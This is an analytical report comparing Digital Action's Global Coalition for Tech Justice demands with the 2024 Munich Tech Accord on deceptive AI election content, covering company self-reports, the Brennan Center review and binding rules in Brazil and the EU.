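# Digital Action on generative AI in elections and the Munich AI Elections Accord

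## Digital Action, its coalition and the AI Elections Accord

Digital Action is a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stricter standards for large technology companies. It convenes the Global Coalition for Tech Justice ("the coalition"), a network of civil society groups and individual experts formed in 2023 to press those companies over the 2024 elections. On 16 February 2024, five months into the coalition's campaign, a group of technology companies announced a voluntary pledge at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of politicians and security officials. The pledge, called the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections ("the Accord"), deals mainly with deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Meta, Google, TikTok and X, the main targets of the coalition's campaign,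 all signed it.

The coalition wanted every large platform to publish an election plan, with resources committed to it, for each country where it operates. The companies in Munich promised efforts against one kind of content until the end of the year. Much of the disagreement between them comes from this difference.

### Digital Action

Bruna Martins dos Santos, speaking for Digital Action at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in October 2023, said the organisation was founded in 2019, according to the session transcript, *Protect people and elections, not Big Tech!* (IGF, 2023). InfluenceWatch, a website of critical profiles of advocacy groups, puts the start in 2018 and names the New Venture Fund, a large US non-profit, as the parent. Digital Action is a fiscally sponsored project, a US legal arrangement in which a registered charity receives grants on a project's behalf.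 The sponsor seems to have changed since 2023, because the Ford Foundation lists Global Impact as the recipient of its money for Digital Action.

That Ford grant began at $510,000 in August 2024. The foundation added $72,916 in January 2026, with an end date of July 2026. Digital Action also lists Luminate, the MacArthur Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Skoll Foundation as funders. MacArthur's grants between 2019 and 2023 totaled just under $1.1 million, according to InfluenceWatch's profile of the coalition. These sums are modest compared with the budgets of the companies in question.

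InfluenceWatch describes the coalition's purpose as censorship. The coalition does call for more moderation, which would mean removing more posts. But the coalition also demands that companies publish government requests to suppress speech, which fits poorly with that description.

Digital Action changed its leadership in March 2025. The Skoll Foundation's short biography *Alexandra Pardal* lists Pardal as interim co-executive director; she had presented the 2024 campaign in public as campaigns director. The foundation's *Dalia Othman* gives the title of co-executive director to Othman, a digital rights advocate who had held the same post at The Engine Room, another non-profit. Digital Action was still active in October 2026, when its home page carried a new report on national AI strategies in South West Asia and North Africa and a joint statement, dated 5 October, on Ecuador's deportation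 of Ola Bini. The page listed staff in Zambia, Palestine, Germany, Spain, the UK and the US.

### The coalition and the Year of Democracy campaign

The coalition appeared in the first half of 2023. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Coalition for Tech Justice* (2023), an entry added that June to a directory of civic technology projects, called it "newly formed" and listed Digital Action as its parent. The coalition's members began contacting the companies in July. The Year of Democracy campaign launched publicly on 15 September, a date Digital Action had announced in the Open Government Partnership post *Five Asks from Global Coalition for Tech Justice to Big Tech Companies*.

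The campaign's complaint was that platforms protected users in some countries better than in others. Pardal told the IGF session that in 2020 Facebook had put 87 percent of its global budget for time spent on classifying misinformation into the United States, while about 90 percent of its users lived elsewhere. The figure came from internal company documents. Pardal also named generative AI among the new tools that make it easier to manipulate voters, but listed it alongside other concerns, including layoffs and weak moderation in languages other than English. The campaign therefore expected media and elite pressure in the US and the EU to push companies to spend more elsewhere, mostly in what the coalition calls the global majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East where most people live.

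The coalition's statements give different figures for its size. At the October 2023 session, one speaker said "over 100" organisations and individuals, and the next said "over 160" organisations. In April 2024 the coalition said it had 160 groups in 55 countries. That figure is plausible, because the public signatory list attached to its demands, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice's *Campaign asks for the 2024 Year of Democracy campaign*, has about 150 organisations and some 50 individuals as of 5 April 2024, and notes that other members are unlisted for security or other reasons. By 14 June an appeal to advertisers, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice's *Join us in Calling for Big Tech to Protect People and Elections* (2024), listed 173 numbered organisations and 52 individuals, but a few organisations appear twice, and signatories are not necessarily members. The phrase "over 200 organisations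 and experts", which the coalition used elsewhere, probably counts organisations and individuals together.

In mid-2024, Digital Action's coalition probably had about 160 or 170 organisations and about fifty individual members. The organisations included Human Rights Watch, Global Witness, the Myanmar Internet Project, Digital Rights Lab Sudan and the Media Alliance of Zimbabwe. The coalition continued after its campaign year, and in September 2025 Digital Action was promoting an analysis that several members had written about a data privacy case against Meta in Nigeria.

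### The companies' pledge

Twenty companies signed at the launch. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, reported that X was a surprise signatory because Elon Musk had sharply cut its content moderation teams, and that the image generator Midjourney was missing. The number of signatories later rose to 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*. They include social networks, AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, the chip designer Arm, and security firms such as McAfee. Microsoft is listed along with LinkedIn and GitHub, which it owns.

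The pledge covers "Deceptive AI Election Content", which the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that do either of two things. They deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and "other key stakeholders" in an election, or they give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The accord does not define "key stakeholders", so it clearly covers a deepfake of the electoral commission's president but may not cover one of a film star endorsing a party.

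In pursuit of seven broad goals, the signatories committed themselves to eight steps "through 2024". In plain words they are:

1. Develop and use technology that lowers the risk. This includes tools that recognise realistic AI images or certify where a file came from, further investment in such tools for audio and video, and work toward attaching machine-readable marks to what users generate.
2. Assess their AI models to learn how people could abuse them to make deceptive election content.
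3. Seek to detect such content on their own platforms, where the person posting it means it for the public and others could take it for real.
4. Seek to deal "appropriately" with what they detect, for example through published policies or labels, with care for satire, art, education, documentary work and political expression.
5. Share good practice with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals when an incident happens.
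6. Tell the public how they handle this content, for instance by publishing their policies.
7. Keep talking to civil society groups, academics and other experts around the world.
8. Support public education about the risk, or tools and organisations that help people judge what they see.

The first step depends on provenance data, which records where a file came from and whether AI made or changed it. The text names two methods, C2PA and SynthID. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching signed metadata to a file so that tampering can be detected. SynthID is a Google watermark within the image or sound itself that software can read but people do not notice. The signatories acknowledge that no technique or combination of techniques can remove the risk.

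The accord's seventh step commits companies to "continuing to engage" with civil society groups like the coalition, through established channels or events, to inform the companies' own understanding. The companies then develop their tools independently, so these groups are heard but have no say in the decisions.

### "Seeking to"

Read strictly, the accord's commitments are promises of effort. A platform that searched for fakes and found none would have kept its commitment even if there were thousands. The signatories are "seeking to detect" and "seeking to appropriately address", "working toward attaching" marks "as appropriate", and "exploring pathways" to share signals. The examples for each step follow the words "may include" or "might include", so a company can choose among them or do something else. According to the launch statement of the Munich Security Conference (2024), the commitments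 also apply only where they are relevant to the services a company provides.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended this looseness, telling O'Brien and Swenson that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that nobody was trying to impose a straitjacket. He was partly right, since a chip designer and a video app cannot make the same promise, and no company could honestly guarantee to catch every cloned voice. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gave the companies credit but found the language weaker than one might have expected. The difficulty of detection explains why the signatories wrote "seeking to detect", but not why they left out things within their control, such as a date for a first report or a count of the fakes they had labelled.

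The accord sets no numerical targets and no deadline other than the end of 2024. It has no common reporting format, outside auditor or penalty for companies that do nothing, and it does not commit anyone to ban or remove deepfakes. One of its seven goals is to evaluate together how well the year's efforts worked, but none of its eight steps sets up such an evaluation. The Munich Security Conference organised follow-up events, including a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a roundtable with 25 participants in February 2025. Its *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* describes these events as occasions for discussion. In November 2025, almost a year after the commitments expired, the conference's website still listed a contact for companies wishing to sign.

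### What falls outside

The largest omission is text. The Accord's definition covers only sound and pictures, so it excludes an AI-written news article, a thousand AI-written comments or a chatbot that types out the wrong polling date. AI-generated material that its makers disclose may also fall outside the Accord, because the concern in the Munich Security Conference text is about "intentional and undisclosed" use. For example, the Accord would be hard to apply to a video that a party leader shared before Indonesia's election in February 2024. It showed the cloned face and voice of Suharto, the dead dictator, and the party leader said that AI had made it. Critics called the video an attempt to sway and intimidate voters.

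The pledge also excludes models and demonstrations intended for research, and models meant primarily for "business-to-business" use, which the signatories say present different risks. A voice model sold mainly to campaign consultancies or telephone marketing firms is therefore outside the scope, even if the audio reaches the public. Platforms' duties to detect and respond apply to content that they host and that the sender intends for public distribution, so they may not cover a voice note in a private family chat.

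Cheapfakes are misleading media made without AI, by cutting a sentence in half, slowing down a speech or putting a false caption on an old photograph. The signatories acknowledge that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes as deepfakes but make no commitment about them. The accord also does not cover how platforms rank and recommend posts, an issue that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist and co-founder of the Integrity Institute, raised on the day of the launch. Nor does it mention the number of moderators a company employs in each language, which is the coalition's central concern.

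### A cloned voice two days before a vote

Suppose that on the Friday before a Sunday election, someone feeds recordings of a candidate's speeches into a public voice-cloning service and makes a clip in which the candidate seems to admit to buying votes. They post it that evening on a large social network. This resembles real cases. Days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, fake recordings of a liberal candidate discussing plans to rig the vote and raise the price of beer spread widely while fact-checkers hurried to expose them.

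If the company behind the voice tool has signed the Accord, it should already have assessed its model for this sort of abuse and be working toward a machine-readable mark in the audio. One of the Accord's general goals includes "reasonable precautions" against the making of such fakes. A careful company might block the voices of known candidates or ask for proof of consent, but none of the eight steps requires either. So the company can keep its commitments even if its service produces the clip. If the tool is mainly a product for businesses, the company has no obligations for it under the Accord.

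On Friday night the clip reaches the platform. If the mark has survived and the platform's software can read it, the platform may recognise the clip in minutes. But if somebody has played the clip through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it on a phone, the signed metadata is gone and the watermark may be too. The platform is then left with detection software, which can be wrong, and user reports, which the Accord lists as an option.

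By Saturday a fact-checker has shown that the clip is false. Under the Accord, the platform must now seek to address it appropriately, and can delete or label it. If the person who posted the clip says it was a joke, the platform must also weigh the protection for satire. The Accord's goals call for a "swift and proportionate" response but set no deadline, so a label added on Monday would not clearly break any promise, even though it would come too late for Sunday's voters. The platform should have a published policy on such content, but it does not have to disclose how many people heard this clip or when it acted, and the Accord gives the candidate no right to an answer.

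The same words could also reach voters by telephone. In January 2024, automated calls in a copy of President Biden's voice discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting in the primary. Such calls involve no social platform, and only the maker of the voice tool has a commitment to keep. If the person on Friday had pasted the confession together from real speeches with an ordinary audio editor instead of an AI tool, the clip would be a cheapfake. Voters might believe it just as readily, but no signatory would have promised to do anything about it.

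## What Digital Action and the coalition said and asked for

In July 2023 the coalition sent Meta, Google, TikTok and X ten demands for the coming election year. Above all, it wanted their election plans for each country, which it calls Action Plans, and a global plan. According to Abo Marq (2023), in *Global Coalition for Tech Justice Warns*, none of the four had replied or shared a plan by late September. The report was written for Misbar, a fact-checking site that has signed the demands.

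### The ten demands

In the text that the Global Coalition for Tech Justice published, each company's plans should commit it to:

1. Check its policies and enforcement against international human rights and electoral standards, and let independent election monitors work.
2. Publish human rights impact assessments by outside experts, commission them where none exist, and use the results in planning.
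3. Spend in proportion to the risk of harm and not the size of the market. For each country, the company should publish what it invests in trust and safety (the staff and systems that write and enforce its content rules) and how many people work in each language or dialect.
4. Offer the full range of protective tools everywhere, including those already tried in the United States, and give reasons for any differences.
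5. Keep its measures running from the months before a vote until the electoral process ends, which may be months after polling day.
6. Hire local staff and larger moderation teams that know the languages, because algorithms perform poorly outside English.
7. Fund fact-checkers, independent media and civil society groups while respecting their independence.
8. Publish its contacts with governments and their requests to suppress speech, end harmful exemptions for politicians, and have political advertisements fact-checked.
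9. Give researchers, journalists and election monitors access to data, keep accurate public libraries of political ads, and accept independent audits of its enforcement.
10. Allow others to document and archive harm on its platform, so that they can test whether its countermeasures work.

The coalition calls these demands "specific, measurable", which is true of some of them. Anyone could check, for example, whether Meta had published the number of its moderators who read Amharic. The demand that plans be "fully and equitably resourced" is not measurable, because the coalition sets no minimum and offers no method for comparing risk between countries. The coalition also wants an online environment free of misinformation, hate speech and manipulation. No platform could deliver that, least of all while protecting free expression, which the coalition demands in the same sentence.

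Another weakness of staffing figures is that they measure effort, not results. A company could double its Hausa team and still miss most false posts in Hausa. The coalition partly concedes this by saying that the effects of spending matter more than the amounts. Even so, the disclosures it demands would give outsiders something to check, which the Accord does not.

### Where AI fits in

The ten demands do not mention generative AI or deepfakes, and this was still true when the coalition updated the list of signatories on 5 April 2024, seven weeks after the Munich announcement. At the launch, campaigners mostly raised older kinds of harm. Abo Marq cites xenophobic violence in South Africa and anti-Muslim hate speech in India. Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International, a coalition member, blamed the hate speech in India on Meta's shortage of moderators and its alleged ties to the ruling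 party.

Several of the demands would still apply to AI content. The fourth applies most directly, because a company that detects or labels deepfakes in the United States would have to do so in Ghana too, or explain why not. The third and sixth matter because software can flag a cloned voice, but someone who knows the language and the country has to judge whether the clip is satire. The eighth would prevent a party from running a synthetic attack ad without a fact-check. The data access and audits in the ninth would let researchers count the fakes a platform had missed and the genuine recordings it had wrongly labelled.

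The list is addressed to platforms, which leaves a large gap. It has no counterpart to the Accord's promises about testing AI models and marking their output, and it would require nothing of a voice-cloning company that runs no social network. Because the coalition does not distinguish falsehoods by how people made them, its demands do cover cheapfakes and AI-written text, which the Accord leaves out. That was a sensible choice for a campaign about neglected countries, but it meant the coalition had no AI demands of its own to compare with the companies' promises when they were made.

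### February 2024: the coalition's silence and other groups' reactions

Three days before the Accord, Pardal spoke at a webinar for investors. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights published the slides as *Disinformation, Deepfakes, and Distrust* (2024). Digital Action's slides cover cuts to trust and safety, algorithms that favour engagement, and weak safeguards outside the United States, but do not mention AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, devoted its part to generative AI and recommended watermarks, rules on what models may generate, and limits on personalised persuasion by campaigns. It also warned that AI policies "aren't enough" without policies on elections, a view close to the coalition's.

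When the companies announced the Accord on 16 February, several other groups responded to it by name. The harshest response came from Free Press, a US media reform group, whose senior counsel Nora Benavidez said in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) that technology companies make vague pledges every election cycle and then fail to deliver fully on them. Benavidez wanted human review of moderation decisions, and objected that the signatories had not committed to hiring teams in the languages concerned. Without such teams, automated tools flag innocent material and miss nuances that a human would catch. Benavidez's points are essentially the coalition's third and sixth demands, applied to AI.

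Public Citizen, a US consumer group, was friendlier. In its *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, executive vice president Lisa Gilbert was "happy" about the voluntary steps but thought self-policing insufficient. She asked AI companies to support pending federal and state laws and to hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video tools, until adequate safeguards and legal protections existed. Common Dreams reported that the group's president, Robert Weissman, told the US Federal Election Commission to ban political deepfakes without delay.

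Accountable Tech (2024), another US campaign group, complained mainly about timing. Its director, Nicole Gill, said that labels on AI content were needed "yesterday" and that voters would struggle to tell truth from fiction without a strong standard for provenance data. She did not object to the pledge being voluntary.

Outside the campaign groups, the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, thought the promised safeguards could help catch deepfakes before they deceived the public. It thought the Accord's greatest weakness was that its commitments were vague and voluntary, with no required reports or benchmarks. It added that half of the companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, and that nobody could judge what they had done since. The economic think tank Bruegel called the pledge only a start in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes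 is a good start* (2024).

Digital Action does not appear to have published any statement that names the Accord. Free Press, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen are not on the coalition's public list of signatories, so their criticisms can't be attributed to the coalition.

### "Latest commitments to work on AI"

The closest Digital Action came to commenting is one sentence in *Securing Big Tech Disclosures in 2024's Year of Democracy* (Pardal, 2024), an article for investors. Pardal writes that the companies' "latest commitments to work on AI" show how reactive their policymaking is, because deepfakes had been a known threat for years.

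The article is undated but probably dates from the second half of February or March 2024. Pardal refers to Pakistan's election of 8 February 2024 and to observers' verdict on it, so the article was written after that. Several of its sentences repeat the webinar slides of 13 February almost word for word.

The "latest commitments" could be Meta's announcement on 6 February that it would label AI-generated images, or the Accord, announced on 16 February. The Accord fits better because Pardal writes of "companies" in the plural. The slides, which came a week after Meta's announcement, also contain nothing about AI commitments, so the subject seems to have come up between the slides and the article. This inference fails if Pardal finished the article before 16 February. The phrase may also cover several promises, since Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of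 AI in Elections* shows that many companies were making them at the time.

Even if Pardal meant the Accord, the criticism is only that it came late. It does not address whether a voluntary pledge can work or what the signatories promised. The rest of the article returns to the campaign's main theme. Pardal lists eight kinds of disclosure that investors should request, including spending on trust and safety by country, moderators by language, and contacts with governments. None of them is about AI, so an investor who followed the list would not learn, for example, how many deepfakes a company had found.

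Pardal also claims that blog posts by Google, YouTube and TikTok about the 2024 elections covered only the US presidential race. This was probably wrong about TikTok, which later pointed to posts on Taiwan, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Indonesia. All four voted in January or February, and TikTok presumably published its plans before those votes.

### The April letter and the companies' replies

On 16 April 2024 TIME reported on a joint letter that the coalition's groups had shared with the magazine. The groups wrote that technology companies had failed to protect people from disinformation, hate speech and influence operations. They also accused the companies of apparently cutting investment in safety and restricting access to data while continuing to profit from hateful advertisements.

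Mona Shtaya, Digital Action's campaigns and partnerships manager, told TIME that many companies had issued press releases about the election year, but that these were often vague and left out details such as the number of moderators for each country, language and dialect. She also cited research by Free Press, which found that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped 17 policies against hate speech and disinformation in a year. Free Press put layoffs at the three companies in that period at more than 40,000, but this figure covers all kinds of staff, so it gives little indication of how many moderators were laid off.

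In reply to the magazine, TikTok pointed to a general statement and to posts on Indonesia, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan, the European Parliament, the US and the UK. Google referred to its statements on the US, India and Europe. Meta said it had given "extensive public information" about major countries, including statements on India, the EU, Brazil and South Africa. X did not respond.

The companies had paid some attention to the rest of the world, though some of the campaign's language suggested otherwise. But their replies together name only ten places, counting the EU as one, in a year with about 65 elections. The ten include only one African country, South Africa, and none from the Middle East. A post about a country is also much less than an Action Plan, and none of the companies answered Shtaya's point by giving moderator numbers.

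Meta, however, was reducing access to its data. In March it had announced that on 14 August it would close CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to track viral posts on Facebook and Instagram. The coalition had asked Meta, in its ninth demand, to reinvest in CrowdTangle and open it up.

TIME called AI-generated disinformation perhaps the biggest concern of the year, but that was the magazine's own judgement, and the passages it quoted from the letter do not mention AI. The letter is easy to confuse with one that more than 200 organisations sent a week earlier. EPIC (2024), a US privacy group that signed the earlier letter, says those organisations asked platforms to require disclosure of AI-generated political content and to prohibit political deepfakes.

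Another AI letter followed later that year, after Elon Musk spread a video with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. In Accountable Tech's *40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* (2024), the groups called for detection systems before the US presidential election, similar systems for other countries voting that year, and labels naming the AI tool used. Digital Action is not among the listed signatories, but several coalition members are, including Global Witness, Check My Ads, Ekō and Media Monitoring Africa, so members who wanted rules for deepfakes evidently pursued them through other alliances.

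### From advertisers to the Partnership on AI

The Global Coalition for Tech Justice (2024) made its strongest claims about AI in an open appeal to advertisers on 14 June 2024. It said that AI had made it easier to create and spread disinformation, target small groups of voters and collect users' data. It also said that AI-generated content on technology platforms had "helped an alleged human rights abuser become president of Indonesia". This is a claim that the content affected the election result, which goes well beyond saying that it existed. The appeal's other examples, from Pakistan, South Africa and Mexico, concern hate campaigns, conspiracy theories and confused voters, and do not mention AI.

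The coalition reasoned that advertisers have influence over the platforms because they pay for them. It cited a survey in which almost 90 percent of UK consumers said they would buy less from a brand whose advertisements appeared beside racist content or hate speech. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people actually buy, and the bodies behind the survey, the Brand Safety Institute and the Trustworthy Accountability Group, work on this problem for the advertising industry. The coalition asked advertisers only to sign a solidarity letter and join the call for better protection, not to withdraw any money. It also made no demand about AI to match its claims.

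After the year's elections, Digital Action was more cautious. It presented its campaign at the last of eight meetings on AI and elections held by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, civil society and researchers. According to the Partnership's *Protecting Global Democracy in the Digital Age*, the media had expected spectacular cases of AI swaying results and instead saw "corrosive effects on political campaigning". Candidates and communities were harmed, especially women and minorities, and trust probably suffered too. This later position is hard to reconcile with the June claim about Indonesia and is easier to defend, though the wording is the Partnership's and may not be exactly what Digital Action said.

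The main example came from Brazil, where deepnudes (sexual deepfakes of real people made without consent) of two women politicians appeared on a social media platform and adult websites before the 2024 municipal elections. One of the women went to court, but the case moved slowly and the platforms took no steps of their own, so there was no timely remedy.

Digital Action's proposed remedy was the Action Plan it had asked every large technology company for in July 2023. A good plan might have given the women a contact who could remove the images from the social network within hours. It would not have affected the adult websites, which the campaign did not address, or the tools that made the images. For those, Brazil would need faster courts or a law that applied directly to the websites and toolmakers.

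### The case for binding rules

In the TIME interview, Shtaya argued for regulation by saying that companies protect people better in the United States "because they are legally and politically accountable" there. If she is right, appeals to conscience will change little in other countries, which need their own ways to hold the companies accountable. The argument is plausible, but revenue and press criticism may also explain the difference, since Meta and Google earn much of their revenue in the United States and face their loudest press critics there.

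The coalition's demands included regulation from the start. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice says that regulators in democratic countries "must step in" where companies fail to protect an election, because democratic institutions are the ultimate guarantors of a fair vote. Where the local government is oppressive or is eroding democracy, it says, regulators in the countries where the companies have their headquarters must take the lead. In its 2023 Open Government Partnership post, the campaign said its strategy also included building support for a new wave of "governance frameworks and enforcement". The coalition therefore meant the Action Plans as steps for companies to take at once, backed by regulation rather than replacing it.

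These calls contain very little about AI law. The coalition does not propose a duty to label synthetic media, a ban on deepfakes of candidates, or any obligation for AI developers. It leaves its members to frame demands on governments to suit their own countries. Public Citizen, by comparison, named an agency and told it what to prohibit. The coalition has good reason for its restraint, since one model law on deepfakes for all its members' countries would give some governments a new tool against satirists and opponents. But the restraint also leaves legislators who agree with the coalition without a text to start from.

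The role for home-country regulators is the boldest and least developed part of the proposal. It addresses a real problem, because a government that spreads disinformation will not punish a platform for carrying it. But somebody would have to decide which governments count as oppressive, and many countries would resent an American agency ruling on posts about their elections. The home country of Meta, Google and X is the United States, whose constitution sharply limits what the state can do about political speech. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and the coalition is unlikely to want Chinese regulators to lead the protection of free elections.

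The United States could avoid some of these problems with a narrower law requiring its companies to publish, for every country where they operate, the staffing and enforcement figures in the coalition's third and ninth demands. The companies might well challenge the law in court. But US officials would not have to judge posts in places like Kampala, and local groups would get the figures they have been requesting since July 2023.

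## What companies did under the Accord and under binding rules

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the signing, is the fullest public check on the Accord. It argues that voluntary commitments cannot replace enforceable rules. The coalition agrees, but the review supports some parts of that claim better than others.

### The Brennan Center's review

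The review drew on three sources, all written by the companies: answers to questions that Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, sent the signatories in May 2024; voluntary progress updates published on the Accord's website in September; and replies to the Brennan Center's December request to all 27 signatories for more information.

The researchers compared each submission with the Accord's eight commitments and rated every commitment as met, partly met, or "failure to report/no progress". They marked a commitment as not applicable if it made no sense for a company. For example, they did not expect the chip designer Arm to have a policy on deepfakes in a news feed. Each company's final score combined its best ratings from the three sources. The researchers accepted the companies' statements without checking them.

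About 85 percent of the signatories responded to Senator Mark Warner. Fewer than half sent an update for the Accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. Across the three rounds, companies addressed an average of about two-thirds of the commitments.

The 85 percent response rate may be slightly too high. It equals 23 of 27 companies, which is all of them except Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), Senator Mark Warner's office named those four as not having replied, but it also listed no reply from Zefr, an advertising technology firm.

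Many of the replies gave little detail. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but did not explain how they look for fakes. The Brennan Center rated each company and gave X the lowest mark for developing technology, assessing its models and cooperating with other companies. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation but did not describe anything it had done there. The reports are also hard to compare because they have no common format.

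The companies had at least one model for reporting on their work. Soon after they signed the Accord, the Brennan Center (2024) had asked each to report monthly on how much AI content it removed, how many people worked on identifying such content, and how many moderators were fluent in the languages of the countries voting that year. The last item is close to the coalition's third demand.

Warner found from the replies that many companies had clear policies and had tested their models before release, but he also saw a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He found that few gave users a clear way to report impersonation, and that the industry had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful content. The lack of information sharing matters most for the Accord, because sharing signals was the part of the pledge that companies could only carry out together.

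A company that worked hard but reported nothing would get the review's lowest rating, the same as a company that did nothing. The review is therefore good evidence that the signatories reported badly, but much weaker evidence that they failed to act.

### Adobe's entry

Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the image generator Firefly, did best on provenance data. It told Warner that it had co-founded C2PA and a related group, the Content Authenticity Initiative. It also attached signed metadata to images from Firefly and to AI images that customers download from its picture library, Adobe Stock. The Brennan Center rated the first commitment, on technology, as met.

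Adobe said it did not believe detection tools were accurate enough yet, but that it supported research on them and would use them once they were reliable. Meanwhile, it read provenance marks on Adobe Stock and required contributors to declare AI-made pictures. The researchers rated the detection commitment as partly met because Adobe had described little beyond self-labelling. They gave the same rating for its response to fakes because Adobe had no rule that dealt directly with elections or misinformation. Adobe got the lowest rating for assessing its models, which it did not address at all.

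Adobe's entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) was again mostly about provenance. The Content Authenticity Initiative had grown to more than 3,300 members, and Adobe had helped US party conventions attach provenance metadata to official campaign material. The entry did not address model assessment, detection, the response to fakes or public transparency, and Adobe sent no update in December.

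The middling mark for detection seems a little harsh. A company that admits its doubts about detectors is more useful to the public than one that claims to detect fakes but gives no error rate. But Adobe's alternative also has a large gap, because metadata doesn't help with fakes from tools that add none, and the Brennan Center warned in 2024 that people can remove C2PA marks in seconds.

### The limits of self-reports

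Reports like Adobe's are decent evidence that a measure exists, partly because outsiders can often check them. Anyone can look for the metadata in a Firefly image. ElevenLabs told Warner that it blocks attempts to clone the voices of active political candidates, and a journalist could test that in an afternoon.

It is much harder to learn from a company whether its measures worked. TikTok told the Brennan Center that in the third quarter of 2024 it found over 97 percent of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies before anyone reported them. That figure leaves out the videos TikTok missed. If it had removed 100 videos, 97 of them on its own initiative, and missed another 900, the figure would still be 97 percent. The policies also cover much more than AI.

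Overall totals can also hide failures outside English. Anthropic reported testing its models for election misuse before votes in places including India, South Africa and Mexico, but this does not show how well its safeguards worked in Hindi or Zulu. A platform that caught nine in ten fakes in English but one in ten in Hausa would still have a high overall rate if most of the fakes were in English. To see the difference, outsiders would need results for each language and a sample of what the platform had missed. The Accord did not require companies to provide either.

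### What the Accord had going for it

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the Accord in GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the 'new reality'*, saying it would not completely solve the problem but would make a difference to the elections still to come that year. The Accord was faster than new legislation, which was an advantage. Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill in late 2024, but the lower house had still not considered it in May 2026, according to Dias (2026) in *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation*. That advantage is smaller when a regulator already has powers. Brazil's electoral court adopted binding rules on AI in campaigns in February 2024, the same month as the Accord.

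A company's measures can also reach countries with no law on the subject. Metadata that Adobe attaches in California, for example, stays with the file in Dhaka unless somebody removes it. Provenance data works only if many companies use the same format, and they had made some progress toward that by September 2024. LinkedIn was labeling files that carried C2PA metadata, TikTok was reading the metadata and adding it to AI content made with its own tools, and Meta had joined the standard's steering committee. It is unclear how much of this the Accord caused, since C2PA predates the Accord and several of these companies had their own reasons to join.

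The Accord gave officials no new power over speech, which should matter a good deal to a coalition with members in Myanmar, Sudan and Zimbabwe.

### After the 2024 commitments ended

The February 2025 roundtable in Munich does not seem to have produced any new commitments. The Munich Security Conference, which organised it with the Democracy and Culture Foundation, mentions none in its account of the meeting.

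The Brennan Center wanted any future accord to include detailed reporting rules and independent audits. Signatories would pay for the audits through a common fund, and a board of outside experts would supervise the auditors. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) called for stable trust and safety staffing between elections and access to data for independent researchers. It also recommended that AI companies match the Santa Clara Principles, transparency standards for social media that include publishing figures on enforcement and on the accuracy of automated decisions. Much of this resembles what the coalition had asked for in July 2023, but the companies do not seem to have agreed to a successor accord on such terms.

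Senator Mark Warner still cited the 2024 Accord in March 2026, when he wrote to 17 companies about the coming US midterm elections. The recipients included Midjourney, Reddit and Bluesky, which had never signed the Accord, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). Warner called the voluntary efforts "imperfect and no substitute" for federal legislation, but also counted them among the only meaningful protections available before the vote.

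The letter was more specific than the Accord. Warner asked AI companies for prominent, visible watermarks, licence terms that bind firms reselling their tools, and rapid-response channels where journalists could have suspicious clips checked. He asked platforms to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, contact victims of impersonation promptly and share information with one another. Like the Accord, the letter had no legal force, and no company appears to have published a reply.

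Some companies published election plans. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found in June that OpenAI was using SynthID and C2PA and had a public tool for checking images. Google had updated its elections page. Meta described labels for AI content but no safeguards for its own AI models, Microsoft did not appear to have updated its earlier commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy. The companies' efforts were uneven, much as in 2024. A week later, a group of US organisations sent its own appeal, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), asking the companies to act against misuse of their services.

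### Binding rules

Brazil's rules on AI in elections apply mainly to campaigns, the EU's to platforms and AI developers, and Singapore's to anyone who publishes a fake of a candidate.

| Rules | Main duty | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: electoral court resolutions of 2024 and 2026 | Campaigns must label AI content and may not use deepfakes to help or harm a candidate | Electoral courts | Removal orders; for deepfakes, loss of candidacy or office |
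| EU: Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections | European Commission | Up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover |
| EU: AI Act | Developers must mark AI output; those who publish deepfakes professionally must disclose them | Mainly national authorities | For labelling breaches, up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover; for banned uses, up to €35 million or 7 percent |
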